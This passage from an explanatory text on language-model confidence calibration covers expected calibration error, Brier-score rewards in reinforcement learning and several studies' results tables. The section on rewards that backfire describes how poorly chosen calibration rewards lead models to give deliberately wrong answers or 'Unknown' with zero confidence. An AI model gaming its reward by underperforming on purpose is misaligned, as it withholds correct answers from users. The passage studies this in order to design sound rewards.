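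Even a limited model can be perfectly calibrated on a known set of questions. If a model is right 83% of the time and 92% confident on average, setting every confidence to 83% reduces ECE to zero without changing its answers. Those confidences would be as useless as Anna's for finding mistakes, but the definition of the target model doesn't require discrimination. A more convincing threshold would be the highest accuracy at which a model can keep both good calibration and discrimination on new questions. Xiao and colleagues didn't measure discrimination, so we can't determine that threshold from their results.

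Their best evidence for a trade-off comes from varying the weight of the calibration penalty. These are averages for the four models on familiar sets of questions:

| Weight of penalty | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 0.102 |
| 0.4 | 80.6% | 0.156 |
| 1 | 77.9% | 0.083 |
| 1.8 | 43.4% | 0.041 |
| Penalty only | 25.5% | 0.005 |

In the last row, the model is guessing among four options with about 25% confidence. In the rest of the table, raising the weight from 0 to 0.4 made both accuracy and calibration worse, so there is no steady trade-off between them. The most accurate models were also better calibrated than the preference-trained models they came from, which had an ECE of 0.174 and were right 58% of the time.

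Much of the extra accuracy may not be a general gain in capability. Training on the question text added 18 points on familiar data sets compared with training on answers alone, even with the penalty, but added nothing on the unfamiliar set. The models may have learned peculiarities of the familiar sets, which can cause overconfidence even if there is no deeper conflict between skill and calibration. The experiment shows only that this penalty can reduce accuracy, not that calibration must suffer beyond some level of skill.

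### A reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration from the start. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and a program marks the answer $z=1$ if it is right and $z=0$ if it is wrong. The reward is the mark minus the Brier penalty:

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$, and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

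$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]$$

The section on scoring showed that the expression in brackets equals $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$. Substituting this gives

$$E[R]=p-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that its answer is right. That maximum is $p^2$, so the model also gets more reward by being right more often. With an answer that is 60% likely to be right, the model averages 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. Switching to an answer that is only 30% likely to be right, and stating 30% confidence, would lower the average to 0.09.

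In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

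| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | AUROC, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier term almost eliminated calibration error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by less than a point. It also improved discrimination, which temperature scaling can't do for a model that gives every answer the same confidence. On the other tasks, ECE was 0.21, which is about half that of the base model but still high.

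With the correctness-only reward, average confidence seems to have risen from about 93% to nearly 100%, judging by the sum of accuracy and ECE. ECE still fell on the trained task because accuracy rose so much. Accuracy hardly changed on the other tasks, so the extra confidence made calibration worse there. Ordinary reinforcement learning may therefore harm calibration mainly on tasks it doesn't train.

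Training on mathematics gave a similar result. The correctness-only reward raised accuracy on mathematics from 56.1% to 72.9% and lowered ECE from 0.39 to 0.26. With the Brier term, accuracy rose to 72.7% and ECE fell to 0.10. On five other sets of questions, the correctness-only reward raised ECE from 0.45 to 0.49, while the Brier term lowered it to 0.25. Accuracy on those sets rose from 47.8% to 52.5% with the correctness-only reward and to 50.9% with the Brier term, so adding the term may have reduced the accuracy gain a little.

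Damani and colleagues also prompted the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Giving the same prompt to the model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE on the reading task from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### Rewards that backfire

Rewarding a model for calibration can favor wrong answers. If the reward is the Brier penalty alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, loses 0.24 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence loses nothing.

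Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer at confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence earns the most if $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases, and if their slopes balance at every probability $p$:

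$$p\,f'(p)+(1-p)\,g'(p)=0$$

To remove the incentive to answer badly, a reward must also give a right answer at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. Damani and colleagues' reward meets this condition, since both answers earn zero at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier penalty violates it, because a right answer at zero confidence would earn −1 while a wrong one would still earn zero. An honest model with probability $p$ of being right would then earn $p(2p-1)$ on average. This is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%, so on hard questions the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

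These rewards are closely related to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer at confidence threshold $t$. Tan and colleagues show that combining the scores from many thresholds produces a reward that satisfies their conditions. If each threshold is weighted by $2(1-t)$, the total is $2c-c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which equals the reward with the Brier term.

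Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several rewards. The table shows its accuracy on reading questions like those in Damani and colleagues' experiment.

| Reward | Both useful paragraphs present | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
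| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier term only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced accuracy proportionally more on harder questions, as the theory predicts. Some models had learned to reply "Unknown" with zero confidence. That may suit a user who wants no guesses, but it discards answers that would often have been right.

The theory didn't predict every result. The doubled penalty hardly affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on a harder set. On the harder set, one reward that meets all the conditions, and so removes the incentive to fail, still cut accuracy on the easiest problems from 53% to 33%.

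The correctness-only reward produced the most overconfidence of the rewards that meet the conditions, while the Brier term left the model well calibrated on the easier mathematics problems. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of their other tests, including those on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a small Gemma 4 model. The exception was Qwen3 on the harder mathematics, where many replies broke the required format. Tan and colleagues tested each model on new questions from its training data set, so only Damani and colleagues' results show how far the improvement in calibration extends to other tasks.

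### Adjusting confidence without checking it

Two other methods change a model's confidence in opposite directions, without comparing it with the right answers. The first, from *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025), rewards confidence. The model writes ten solutions to each question, and a program ranks them by the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the positions in the answer. Preference training then favours the solutions with larger gaps.

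With PPO, ECE fell in four of six comparisons and accuracy rose in five. The small model Phi-2 improved from 54.5% to 61.1% on commonsense questions, while its ECE fell from 0.251 to 0.196. Its average confidence probably stayed close to 80%, so the better calibration would have come from higher accuracy. With DPO, accuracy rose to 59.8% but ECE rose to 0.309.

Rewarding confidence can directly improve an underconfident model's calibration. With this reward, Gemma 2 2B's ECE on easy science questions fell from 0.161 to 0.051, while its accuracy stayed at 97%. A model that is right 97% of the time can be overconfident by at most three points on average, so most of the original error must have been underconfidence. The same reward could worsen an overconfident model's calibration, and van Niekerk and colleagues warn that it may reinforce confident mistakes. They didn't test whether the calibration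 gains carried over to unfamiliar tasks.

Jin and colleagues instead reward uncertainty. Their method, bilevel optimization, solves two linked problems at once. The first is to train the model to give right answers. The second is to adjust a set of temperature-like settings so that the model's probabilities are more spread out on a separate set of questions, whose answers the method doesn't need. Linking the two is meant to keep the model from losing accuracy as it becomes less confident.

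After training on Alpaca, all four models were better calibrated on the multiple-choice questions, where a temperature fitted on Alpaca had failed for two of them:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 66.8% | 64.5% | 0.178 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 44.7% | 45.0% | 0.058 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.7% | 59.0% | 0.112 | 0.088 |
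| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 51.6% | 0.335 | 0.082 |

Mistral's calibration improved the most, but its accuracy fell by eight points, so the repair did not preserve the gain. Results for Llama and Mistral also varied considerably when Jin and colleagues repeated the training. For open-ended questions, they trained the models on one trivia set and measured agreement among sampled answers on another. Average calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.067 and accuracy did not fall, although OLMo's calibration got very slightly worse.
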